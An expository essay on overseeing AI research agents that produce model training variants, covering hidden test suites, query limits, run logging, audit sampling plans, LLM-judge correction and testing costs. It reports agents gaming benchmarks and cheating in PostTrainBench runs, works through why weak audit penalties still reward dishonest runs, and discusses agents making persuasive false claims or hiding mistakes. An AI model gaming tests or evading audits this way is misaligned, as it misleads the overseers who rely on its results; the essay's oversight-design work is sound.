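Developers can also limit what agents learn from each test by reporting only a rounded score or a pass or fail result. On a test with 2,000 items, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05 percentage points, so a score rounded to the nearest whole point will rarely reveal anything about a single item, and a pass or fail result will reveal even less.

Coarse feedback didn't hold back the agents in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues. It might hold agents back at a safety gate, because an agent that learns only that a variant failed can't tell which of ten safety properties it damaged. A reasonable compromise is to give agents detailed results on an open suite and only a pass or fail on the hidden one.

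A query limit caps how many times agents may use the hidden test. Wen and colleagues found that it suppressed gaming only at extreme settings, such as ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks.

Query limits are more useful against accidental overfitting. Suppose agents screen 1,000 variants on an open suite and may send only 50 to the hidden suite. Under the worst-case formula for pass-or-fail feedback, the hidden suite then needs about 47,000 items instead of 870,000, which is still a large test.

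Agents that share their findings need a joint limit. The alternative is to stop them from sharing, which could slow the research. In a single run on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues' agents closed 17.1% of the safety gap when they could not read one another's results, compared with 23.3% when they could.

### Registering the method and counting every run

An agent that has seen its results can pick the seed and metric that look best, or choose a convenient explanation. Registration prevents this by requiring the agent to commit to these choices before it sees a score, as with the frozen method papers in the 1,601-method study. For a safety gate, the record should include the code, the data, the random seeds and the metric the change is meant to improve. If the agent names five seeds in advance, the developer can use their average score instead of the best one.

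The record also needs to identify the exact training data. For every data source, the structured-recipe system stores a digest, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches.

Registration takes time, and requiring it for every small experiment could make agents less effective. During development, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse under a fixed workflow than when they could run small trials in any order they chose. A developer could let agents experiment freely on their own data and require registration only for runs that go to the gate.

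An agent could still register 200 methods and report only the one that scored best by chance. The developer therefore has to log every scored run, including reruns of the same weights and runs that differ only in their seed, and count each one as a trial when correcting for multiple tests. The log should be stored with the evaluator. Wen and colleagues kept theirs outside the agents' workspaces to prevent accidental deletion, which also protects against deliberate deletion.

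Complete logs also help developers catch cheating afterwards. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), a judge model reviewed the records of 90 PostTrainBench runs without access to the verdicts of the benchmark's own auditors. It flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating. It missed the eleventh, whose record lacked the script that prepared the training data.

The usual penalty for a flagged run may be too weak to deter an agent that optimizes only for its score. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) averages three runs on each benchmark, audits one of them, and resets it to the untrained model's score if the audit finds a violation. If the untrained model scores 10, an honest run 40 and a dishonest run 70, then dishonest runs still average 50, compared with 40 for honest ones, even when the audit picks a run at random and never misses a violation. To deter cheating, the developer would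 have to audit more runs or disqualify all of an agent's work after one violation.

### Replacing the tests

All of these defences slow overfitting, but a test that developers keep using will eventually need replacing. The simplest approach is to rotate the prompts. A developer might write 6,000 prompts and draw 500 at random for each variant. After 120 variants, agents have had feedback on each prompt ten times on average, so a larger pool only delays the problem. The developer has to keep adding new prompts and moving old ones to the open suite.

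New tests need checking before they enter the suite. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark. They also required at least 25 independently graded items and counted prompts generated from one template as a single scenario, so a benchmark of 500 prompts from 20 templates would have failed.

Another approach is to have a model write new tests for each round, so that the agents can't memorise them in advance. Petri's auditor model did this in the 1,601-method study. Anthropic, which built Petri, says it lets a researcher test a new hypothesis about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work.

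They may still adapt to the auditor's habits, and the target may notice that the situation is artificial. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the conversations more realistic. Anthropic says a later add-on, Dish, goes further by running the audit with the model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. Petri now works with Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in much more depth. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so an outside organisation can now renew the scenarios.

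Developers can also search for whole categories of test. Anthropic's abstractive red-teaming method looks for types of user request, described in ordinary language, that reliably make a model break its intended character. A category can produce many new prompts, so it should stay useful longer than any single prompt.

Real conversations are a third source. Williams and colleagues found that they predict changes in misbehaviour better than deliberately difficult prompts. They also contain situations nobody thought to write down, and new conversations arrive continuously. However, the developer has to protect users' privacy and keep conversations reserved for testing out of the training data. Past conversations also help little with testing a new ability, because nobody has used it yet.

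### Running old and new tests side by side

Scores on two versions of a test are not comparable. Suppose the baseline failed on 2% of the old prompts and a new variant failed on 3% of the new ones. The variant may be less safe, or the new prompts may be harder. The same problem will affect PostTrainBench, because Rank and colleagues plan to replace its benchmarks as agents master them and to switch to newer base models.

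The developer can fix this by running both versions of the test on the same models during the changeover. If the baseline also fails on 3% of the new prompts, the variant is probably no worse. The developer should then compare later variants with the baseline's new score rather than convert old scores, because the difference in difficulty may vary between models. Any absolute limit also needs adjusting, or a harder test will make the gate stricter without anyone noticing.

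With generated tests, the baseline needs a new audit whenever the auditor, the judge or the instructions change. Saving the instructions and using the same ones for the baseline and the variant also helps. Each audit will still produce different conversations, so the comparison needs more conversations than it would with a fixed set of prompts.

The changeover requires one extra round of testing for each model the developer wants to keep as a reference. With five reference models and 500 new prompts, that is 2,500 answers, far fewer than screening 1,000 variants requires.

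### Signs that a test is overfit

A growing gap between the visible and hidden scores is the clearest warning. The gap itself proves little, because the hidden test may simply be harder, so the developer also needs a control, meaning a model that nobody chose or trained using the visible test:

overfitting = (variant's hidden failure rate − variant's visible failure rate) − (control's hidden failure rate − control's visible failure rate)

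| | Visible test | Hidden test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Variant | 1% | 4% | 3 points |

In this example, 1 point of the variant's gap is due to harder prompts, and the other 2 points suggest overfitting. With 500 prompts in each test, the 2-point estimate is uncertain by about 2.7 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 prompts in each test, the uncertainty falls to about 1.4 points. These figures treat the four results as independent. Giving both models the same prompts should reduce the uncertainty somewhat.

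*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses the same subtraction to look for leaked test items. It compares a model trained on some of the items with an otherwise identical model trained without them, and repeats the comparison with five seeds. Developers rarely have such a perfect control, but an older model or one from another company can be good enough to show whether a new test is harder.

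The check needs repeating after later training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* found that the advantage from leaked questions could fade almost to zero after 25 billion more tokens of pretraining, but then came back after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data. A baseline can therefore look uncontaminated while its variants benefit from an old leak. Reinforcement learning also raised scores on similar tests that had not leaked, so the gap between leaked and unleaked questions may understate the leak's effect.

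A second warning sign is that accepted variants fail on fresh prompts. Suppose a developer takes 100 variants that passed the 500-prompt gate in the earlier example and tests them on new prompts of equal difficulty. About 95 should pass again. If the results were independent, fewer than 90 would pass only about 1% of the time. However, all 100 variants are tested on the same new prompts, so an unusually hard set would lower the whole count. The developer should therefore test the control on those prompts too.

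A model can overfit to an LLM judge in the same way. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a model learned to write medical notes by optimising a judge's score for completeness. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 0.81% to 22.12%, and a stronger reference model rated the notes 2.11 points lower on an 18-point scale. A developer who tracked only the judge's score would have had no reason to look for the problem. After seeing eight notes with both sets of ratings, an editing model added penalties for invented findings to the judge's instructions. With training against the revised judge, the share was 0.19% and the reference model's ratings improved.

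### When to retire a test

A developer should stop relying on a test once its questions have leaked, its scoring has proved faulty or its results no longer match those on fresh prompts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason for dropping that programming test about 18 months after the company published it. OpenAI had used the test to track dangerous capabilities as well as progress. It now recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

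A benchmark's popularity is a reason for caution even if its test data hasn't leaked. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have raised scores on PostTrainBench since its release in March 2026. Some of that progress is probably real, but each new system has also benefited from earlier results on the same seven benchmarks.

A regression suite should keep tests on which the baseline model scores perfectly, even though those tests can no longer measure progress. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, because they needed room for improvement. If the baseline refuses all 500 requests in an old regression test, the test can't show that a variant is safer, but it can clearly show that a variant has started to comply.

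An old safety test is still useful after it leaks, because leaks usually distort results towards a pass. A pass is weak evidence, since the variant's training data may have contained similar prompts, but a failure despite that advantage probably means something has gone wrong. Old tests also take few resources to run and allow a new model to be compared with one from two years ago. A developer can therefore keep a small set of them as grounds for rejecting a variant, but never for approving one.

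### Shared blind spots

The main objection to generated tests is that similar models write, take and grade them. If these models all miss a kind of harm, the auditor won't test for it and the judge won't recognise it. Fresh prompts don't help, since every new version will omit the same harm. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, and in the experiment with medical notes, one model supplied the reference ratings and rewrote the judge's instructions.

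Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models gives some reason to take this seriously. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment that severe, and it has since added tests for the behaviours involved. The failure could have had other causes, such as tests that were too short or unrealistic, but it does show that a developer with extensive automated auditing can miss a serious problem.

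One response is to use models from different companies for the different roles. *Open-Endedness Bench* reports a median difference of 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the same judge scored the same record twice, and 0.08 when a different judge was used. The choice of judge therefore affects the score, but agreement between two judges doesn't prove that both are right, since they may have learned from much the same text.

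Even partly independent tests are useful. If two suites each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, running both leaves only 4% undetected. If the second suite also misses half of the faults that the first misses, running both leaves 10% undetected, which is still half the rate for a single suite.

Developers can measure the overlap by planting faults. One system for ordinary software, described in the work on verifier hardening, creates faulty versions of a program that the existing tests miss, then writes new tests that the faulty versions fail and the original passes. Similarly, a developer could fine-tune copies of the baseline to be deceptive or careless with private data, see which copies each suite catches, and add tests for the ones it misses. This measures blind spots only for faults that somebody has thought of, and planted faults may be easier to detect than natural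 ones.

Tests from real use and from human experts are the best answer to the objection, because their content doesn't depend on what a model can generate. If the judge can't detect the harm in a real conversation, a person still has to.

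## Human audit budgets and random spot checks

People can examine only some of the variants that a gate accepts. What they learn depends on which variants they choose, how long they spend on each and how many faults they overlook. Factory inspectors and tax auditors have worked on the same problem for decades, and developers can borrow many of their methods.

### What an auditor examines

An auditor of an accepted variant can start by checking that the code change does what the agent claimed and nothing more. The auditor then reads a sample of the training data, tries the model on requests outside the regression suite, and compares the agent's stated reasons with the code and the results. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) lists similar tasks for auditors of AI-run science: checking the code, the data, and whether the reported result follows from the code. Reading the model's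 answers alone isn't enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors that output review doesn't reliably catch.

Nobody seems to have published timings for audits of training variants. Suppose an auditor spends 20 minutes on the code, 30 on the data, 50 reading 50 answers and 20 on the agent's reasons. That makes two hours, or $300 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. For most faults, each method cost them no more than about $6 in agent time, plus half an hour on one GPU. One person would need about 80 working weeks to audit all 1,601 methods, or about eight to audit a tenth of them.

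According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, reviewing every output is worthwhile when checking takes much less effort than producing. Checking a training variant may well take more effort than producing it, so the developer has to review only a sample.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

The best-measured case of people trying to keep up with AI output comes from ordinary programming. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

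The company reached its target in April 2026. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left a written comment on about 21%, down from 39%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

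AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than other changes to get from the first human review to a decision, after adjusting for author, month and size. He and colleagues found no extra rounds of review, but a study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

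The loss of human review did no visible damage at the company. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. Human review may have been finding few problems, or the damage may take longer to appear. The researchers caution that these measures miss many defects and incidents. They studied one enthusiastic company with unlimited tool budgets, where developers chose when to adopt AI.

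The reassuring part of the result may not apply to safety audits. A programming fault often breaks something that a user notices, but a model that has become more willing to help a poisoner can still work normally for everyone else. Safety audits probably do face the same shortage of reviewers, since it arises whenever output grows faster than the number of people who can judge it.

### How many audits it takes

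Let r be the share of accepted variants that are unacceptable and s the audit sensitivity. Each random audit then has an r × s chance of finding an unacceptable variant, and n audits all miss with probability (1 − r × s)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer needs

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r × s)

| Accepted variants that are unacceptable | Audits needed if auditors recognise every fault | Audits needed if they miss half |
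|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These figures assume a very large number of accepted variants. In the earlier example, the gate accepted about 913 of 1,000 variants, including seven or eight unacceptable ones. If there were eight, auditors who never made mistakes would need to check about 285 variants, nearly a third of those accepted, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one unacceptable variant.

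Finding one unacceptable variant is also much easier than finding them all. If people audit 10% of accepted variants and recognise half of the faults, they have only a 5% chance of catching any given unacceptable variant. If there are eight such variants, they have about a one-in-three chance of catching at least one. Even perfect auditors would have to examine 95% of the accepted variants to catch 95% of the unacceptable ones.

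Random audits are much better at measuring how well the gate works. Suppose auditors examine 300 accepted variants at random and find three unacceptable ones. If they recognise every fault, an estimated 1% of accepted variants are unacceptable, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If they recognise only half, the estimate and both ends of the interval double.

To estimate the gate's false-pass rate, meaning the chance that it accepts an unacceptable variant, the developer also needs to audit some rejected variants. In the example, the gate rejected about 87 variants, of which around 42 were unacceptable. The developer needs to estimate the number of unacceptable variants among both the accepted and the rejected to learn that the gate passed about 15% of the 50 unacceptable variants. Audits of rejected variants also show how many acceptable ones the gate rejects.

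Random audits can show a developer whether the gate is working, but they can't replace it. If auditors miss half the faults, a developer who relied on a 10% spot check instead of the gate would let through about 95% of the unacceptable variants, compared with 15% with the gate.

### Where to spend a fixed budget

Choosing variants at random wastes many audits on harmless changes. The US tax authority (IRS) has the same problem. It audits a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and separately audits suspicious returns to collect money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used returns from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could do both. Each simulated year had over 10,000 returns and a budget of 600 audits.

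| How they chose returns | Unreported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mixed, with known probabilities | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing the most suspicious returns found over three times as much money as auditing at random. But it gave a badly biased estimate of total unreported tax, because the model that made the estimate was trained mostly on unusual returns.

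The mixed method sorts returns into groups by predicted risk and draws more often from the riskier groups. Every return has a known chance of selection. To estimate the total, Henderson and colleagues divide each audited amount by that chance, so a return with a 1-in-50 chance of selection stands for 50 returns. The estimate is right on average but less precise than one from a fully random sample.

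The same method works for training variants. Suppose a gate has accepted 900 variants, of which eight are unacceptable. People can audit 60. The developer rates 100 of the accepted variants as risky, perhaps because they change the reward or barely passed the gate. This group contains six of the unacceptable variants, and the auditors recognise every fault in the variants they check.

| Plan | Audits of the 100 risky variants | Audits of the other 800 | Unacceptable variants found, on average |
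|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 7 | about 53 | 0.5 |
| Risk-based | 60 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 40 | 20 | 2.5 |

The risk-based plan finds the most, but it provides no information about the other 800 variants. Under the mixed plan, a risky variant has a 40% chance of an audit, so each unacceptable one that auditors find counts as 2.5. Variants in the other group have a 2.5% chance, so each unacceptable one found there counts as 40. On average, the weighted count equals the true total of eight.

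The standard error of that total is about 9 under the mixed plan and 10.5 under the random one, so neither plan can measure such a low rate with 60 audits. A developer would have to pool results over many months. But the mixed plan finds almost five times as many unacceptable variants as the random plan and estimates the total slightly better. If the developer's idea of risk were wrong, this advantage would shrink or disappear, and the developer would eventually discover the mistake from the audits of the other 800.

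It is a mistake for the developer to report the fault rate in targeted audits as the rate for all variants. *CARE* (2026) describes an inspection system for customer-service agents that keeps separate queues and totals for each kind of inspection to prevent this.

### Acceptance sampling and Dodge's continuous plan

Acceptance sampling uses a sample to decide what to do with the items nobody has inspected. Dodge and Romig developed it in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) for goods that arrive in lots. An inspector examines a random sample from each lot and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of faults. In many plans, the inspector examines every item in a lot that fails.

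Suppose a developer groups variants that pass the gate into lots of 100, audits 20 from each lot, and keeps the other 80 unaudited only if all 20 are acceptable. A lot with five unacceptable variants would pass 32% of the time, and a lot with ten would pass about 10% of the time. If auditors check every variant in the failed lots and remove every fault, lots that started with five unacceptable variants end up with 1.6 on average.

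A research loop produces a continuous stream, so waiting for a full lot would delay decisions. In 1943 Harold Dodge proposed a plan for continuous production lines, known as CSP-1. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes it and its many successors. Applied to variants that have passed the gate, it works like this:

1. Auditors examine every variant until they have found i acceptable ones in a row.
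2. They then examine only a random fraction f of the variants.
3. As soon as they find an unacceptable one, they go back to examining every variant.

If a constant share p of the variants is unacceptable, the share that auditors examine in the long run is

F = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ)

If auditors recognise every fault and the developer replaces each faulty variant with an acceptable one, the remaining share of unacceptable variants is p × (1 − F). The table uses i = 50 and f = 1/10.

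| Unacceptable before the audit | Variants audited | Unacceptable after the audit | Unacceptable after the audit if auditors miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% | 7.0% |

With perfect auditors, the long-run share of faulty variants left after auditing never exceeds about 2.2%, because auditing increases when more variants are faulty. If auditors miss half of the faults, this limit disappears, because they return to full auditing less often and still miss half of the faults when they do.

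Dodge assumed a constant fault rate. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, though a different one, which is 15% in this example. In the worst case, every variant is good during full auditing and bad during sampling. Fifty good variants are then followed by an average of ten bad ones, the last of which is caught by a random audit, so an average of nine bad variants get through out of every 60.

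Hryniewicz reports the criticism that only an omniscient "evil demon" could produce this pattern. A research agent is unlikely to produce it, and the developer can make it even harder by not telling agents when auditors are sampling.

A sudden jump in the fault rate is more plausible, for instance when agents adopt a new technique that makes 20% of their variants unacceptable. If auditors checked a random tenth of the variants and never missed a fault, they would find the first bad one after the agents had produced 50 variants on average, by which time about nine other bad variants would have got through. The agents would have to produce 149 variants for the auditors to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one.

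The plan also creates an uneven workload for auditors. If 5% of variants are unacceptable, each period of full auditing averages about 240 variants, or 480 hours at two hours per audit. The agents would have to wait, because skipping the audits would void the guarantee. A later version, CSP-2, returns to full inspection only if a second fault turns up soon after the first. A standard from the standards organisation ASTM also includes a version for short production runs, which needs fewer good items in a row.

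### What to do after finding a fault

Auditing the next 50 variants doesn't check the ones people have already accepted. In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (1959), Derman, Johns and Lieberman changed what happens after a fault is found during sampling. In one version, inspectors reject the whole segment of production that the faulty item came from, and in another they inspect all of it.

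*Production record review*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires drug manufacturers to investigate any batch that fails its specifications, even after distributing it. The investigation must include other batches of the same drug and other drugs that may share the problem.

A training variant's related batches are all the variants built on it and those that share its data, reward or technique. These can be nearly every variant in a run, as in Chen and colleagues' work on sycophancy. The developer should stop using the related variants as baselines until someone has checked them.

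The developer can automate part of that checking. Once an auditor has described the fault, the developer can write a test for it, confirm that the faulty variant fails, and run the test on every accepted variant. People then need to examine only the variants that fail and a random sample of the rest. The developer also adds the test to the regression suite, so one auditor's finding can improve the screening of every later variant.

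### Correcting many LLM judgments with a few human labels

Auditors can also save time within a single audit. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out, a small set of human labels gives a noisy estimate, while a large set of LLM judgments gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. People grade a random sample of answers, and an LLM judge grades the same sample plus many other answers:

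estimate = human rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the sample)

If the judge flags a larger share of answers in the sample than elsewhere, the sample probably happens to contain more harmful answers than usual, so the formula lowers the estimate. The original method sets the weight w to 1. A later version, PPI++, adjusts w to make the estimate more precise, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

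Suppose people grade 500 answers and find ten harmful ones, or 2%. The judge flags 4.4% of the same answers but 3.76% of 10,000 others. With a weight of 0.45 on that difference, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 2% + 0.45 × (3.76% − 4.4%), or about 1.7%.

The weight matters a good deal when harmful answers are rare. The earlier judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. If the true harmful rate is 2%, the 500 human labels alone give an uncertainty of about ±1.2 percentage points. Adding the 10,000 judgments with a weight of 1 raises this slightly, to 1.3 points, because most of the judge's flags are false alarms. With the best weight, about 0.45, the uncertainty falls to 0.95 points. Reaching that precision without the judge would take about 830 human labels, so using it saves around 330.

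A poor LLM judge saves much less human labeling. In *The RAT* (2026), which uses a different statistical model for the same purpose, adding 5,000 LLM judgments to 200 human labels narrowed the confidence interval only from 0.094 to 0.080. About 76 more human labels would have narrowed it as much. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of 39,716 comparisons between chatbot answers. The paper's method tries to predict where the judge will agree with people and filters the judgments accordingly.

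People also have to choose the sample at random or with known probabilities. If they grade only the answers that look suspicious, the formula corrects for the judge's mistakes using an unrepresentative set of them.

### Planting known faults

Prediction-powered inference treats the human labels as correct, and all the audit calculations depend on the auditors' sensitivity, the share of faulty variants they recognise, which is unknown in advance. A developer can measure it by adding variants with known faults to the audit queue without telling the auditors which they are. If the auditors recognise 28 of 40, their sensitivity is about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 54% to 83%. Finding three unacceptable variants in 300 random audits would then suggest that 1.4% of variants are unacceptable, instead of 1%.

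At two hours each, those 40 audits take 80 hours that auditors could have spent on real variants. But regular planted faults also give auditors a reason to keep looking, since someone who has examined 100 acceptable variants in a row may stop expecting to find anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting bad outputs among the decisions that people review, partly to keep reviewers engaged and maintain their skills.

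The result depends heavily on how hard the planted faults are to find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a study of whether an AI assistant helps people check an agent-written research paper. The study involved planting 25 errors per paper and having a language model rate each as easy, medium or hard. A developer could report sensitivity separately for each level. Faults that escaped earlier audits make especially good tests if the current auditors haven't seen them. The system must also mark every planted variant in its own records, or one could become the next baseline.

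The same approach works for automated auditors. In *ReproBridge* (2026), the AI auditors Codex and Claude looked for invalid reproductions of machine-learning results, and two people checked 818 outcomes. Codex caught 79.5% of the outcomes that the people judged invalid, and Claude caught 61.5%. Such auditors could help a developer decide which variants people should examine first, but they would miss too many faults to replace human audits.

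### Rare faults, trusting auditors and persuasive agents

Human audits can miss a rare, severe fault because people can't check enough samples. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trials, they would have to audit the same 30,000 trials that an automated test would need, which would take 60,000 hours. Developers therefore have to use large automated tests for known severe failures, but they can have people audit every variant that might have serious consequences, such as the 20 finalists in the earlier example.

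It makes sense to have two auditors check each of those finalists. If each auditor recognises half of the faults and their misses are independent, together they recognise 75%. For ordinary spot checks, one auditor per variant is better, because under the same assumptions 100 single audits find on average a third more unacceptable variants than 50 double audits.

The second auditor should be likely to notice different problems from the first. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, pairs of human reviewers made the same criticism only 3.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for pairs of AI reviewers. A human and an AI reviewer overlapped 5.1% of the time, so an AI reviewer could be a useful second auditor when the first is human.

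Another objection is that auditors come to trust the automated gate too much. If the gate is nearly always right, auditors can easily approve its decisions without much thought, and doing so rarely has visible consequences. Approvals without comment increased at the company that He and colleagues studied, which fits this worry, although heavy workloads could explain the increase equally well. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones, but their stated trust may differ from how they review.

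Developers can make careless approval harder by hiding the gate's scores until the auditor has written down a verdict, and by asking for the evidence behind it. They can also limit how many audits each person does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the work, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. If auditors detect a smaller share of planted faults as their workload rises, they are auditing too much. Approval counts wouldn't reveal this because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, they don't show how thoroughly anyone looked.

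Auditors have long taken a clear, thorough account as a sign of careful work, but agents can now write persuasive ones with almost no effort. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers of academic papers should therefore mostly disregard the prose. Auditors can similarly examine the code, data and behaviour first, and read the agent's reasons only after reaching a provisional verdict.

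The explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. DiscoveryAgent's automated test takes 50 claims from each research report and has an auditor check them against the underlying files, marking each one as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. A human auditor could do the same with a few randomly chosen claims, such as "the new data contains no refusals" or "the learning rate is unchanged". An agent can make a false claim sound convincing, but that doesn't help it if the auditor checks the file.

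## Whether testing can keep pace: cost, delay and tiers of tests

A research loop can produce variants faster than people can check them. In the 1,601-method study, a typical 48-hour run scored about 150 methods, or roughly three an hour. Suppose a developer wants a two-hour human audit of every variant and keeps an average of 1.5 auditors on duty day and night. The auditors would complete 0.75 audits an hour, enough to cover about a quarter of the variants produced at that rate.

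### A queue that never clears

After 48 hours, the agents have submitted 144 variants, the auditors have checked 36, and 108 are waiting. Clearing the backlog would take six more days even if the agents stopped. If they carry on, the backlog grows by 54 variants a day.

Capacity that only just exceeds the arrival rate still leaves long delays. In the simplest queueing model, where variants arrive at random and tests vary in length, the average time from submission to result is

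1 ÷ (tests the developer can complete per hour − variants arriving per hour)

If three variants arrive each hour, the average delay is ten hours when the developer can run 3.1 tests an hour, and one hour when it can run four. Agents will therefore get results quickly only if the developer has substantial spare capacity.

The queue stops growing if each agent has to wait for its result before it proposes another variant. If five agents together produce three variants an hour, each agent spends 100 minutes on a variant. At 0.75 audits an hour, each agent would get a result only every 6 hours and 40 minutes and would spend three quarters of its time waiting.

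If the developer can't add auditors and won't accept untested variants, something else has to give:

- It can reject the variants that nobody has time to test. Three quarters of the proposals then go to waste, including most of the good ones. Testing only those with the highest capability scores wastes less, but favours variants close to the safety limit.
- It can test each variant less. The same auditors could keep up if each audit took a little under 30 minutes. Smaller automated tests also make more mistakes. If the earlier gate used 125 prompts instead of 500 and allowed three failures, false passes at a 4% failure rate would rise from 15% to 26%, and false rejections at a 2% rate from 5% to 24%.
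- It can test changes in batches. Batches of four would already use all the auditors' time, with none left to find the culprit when a batch fails. With batches of 16 and 5% of changes unacceptable, bisection needs about 0.6 audits an hour, or more if some batches contain two culprits. But reading the code and data for 16 changes takes much longer than for one, so batching helps more with automated tests than with human audits.
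- It can slow the proposals to less than 0.75 an hour, for instance by having agents screen their own ideas and submit only the best of every five.

### What tests cost

Automated tests can cover much more than human testers can, but their costs vary enormously. At the cheap end, *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes running 108 simulated conversations with a chat product in 12 minutes for $0.17, work that would have taken one person 27 hours. Those conversations tested product quality, but short safety conversations should cost about as much with similar models.

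Testing a model as an agent that uses tools over many steps costs far more. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks is roughly $800. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for even longer tests, including PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers.

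| Test | Cost of one pass | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 108 simulated conversations | $0.17 | 12 minutes |
| 700 capability questions in the 1,601-method study | not reported | minutes on one GPU |
| Eight agent benchmarks | about $800 | not reported |
| MLE-bench, 75 competitions | about $5,500 | 24 hours per competition |
| PaperBench, 20 papers | about $9,500 | 12 hours per paper |

The agent tests in the table measure capability. There are few published prices for safety suites, but a safety test that has a model work for 12 hours needs about as much computing as a capability test of the same length.

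By comparison, a small training variant costs about $7. Half an hour on one GPU costs about $1.25 at the article's price of $2.50 an hour, though the newer chip that Chen and colleagues used may cost more, and agent time can add as much as $6. Running the eight agent benchmarks on that variant would cost over 100 times as much. For all 1,601 methods, the tests would cost about $1.3 million and the variants about $11,000. This comparison overstates the gap for very small models, which are much cheaper to run than the commercial ones behind the $800 figure. It is more realistic for small changes to a large model.

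For a finished frontier model, by contrast, testing costs far less than training. The same article puts the training cost at $50–100 million. Running the whole $40,000 leaderboard eight times, for all nine of its models, would cost about $320,000, less than 1% of that. A developer can therefore afford almost any existing test for a release candidate, but only the cheapest ones for every variant.

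Researchers have cut the computing needed to run benchmarks of single questions by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the ranking of models nearly the same. For agent benchmarks, the best reported reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, and no general method exists for tests that involve training a model. Even the larger reductions may not carry over to a safety gate. A few questions can be enough to rank models, but a safety regression could affect only the questions that the developer dropped.

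Another way to save money is to stop a test once its outcome looks clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether an agent will solve its task and halts the attempt when the prediction is confident enough. On three benchmarks, it used far fewer steps and largely preserved each agent's success rate. Stopping early is riskier in safety tests, because an agent that has behaved well for 50 steps may still delete the evidence of a mistake at step 60.

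### Behaviour that takes days to appear

More computers shorten a test only if its parts can run at the same time. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading the attempts over hundreds of virtual machines. But the steps within one attempt have to run in order, because each depends on the one before. If a model starts to hide its mistakes only after 12 hours on a project, the test has to cover those 12 hours of work to detect it.

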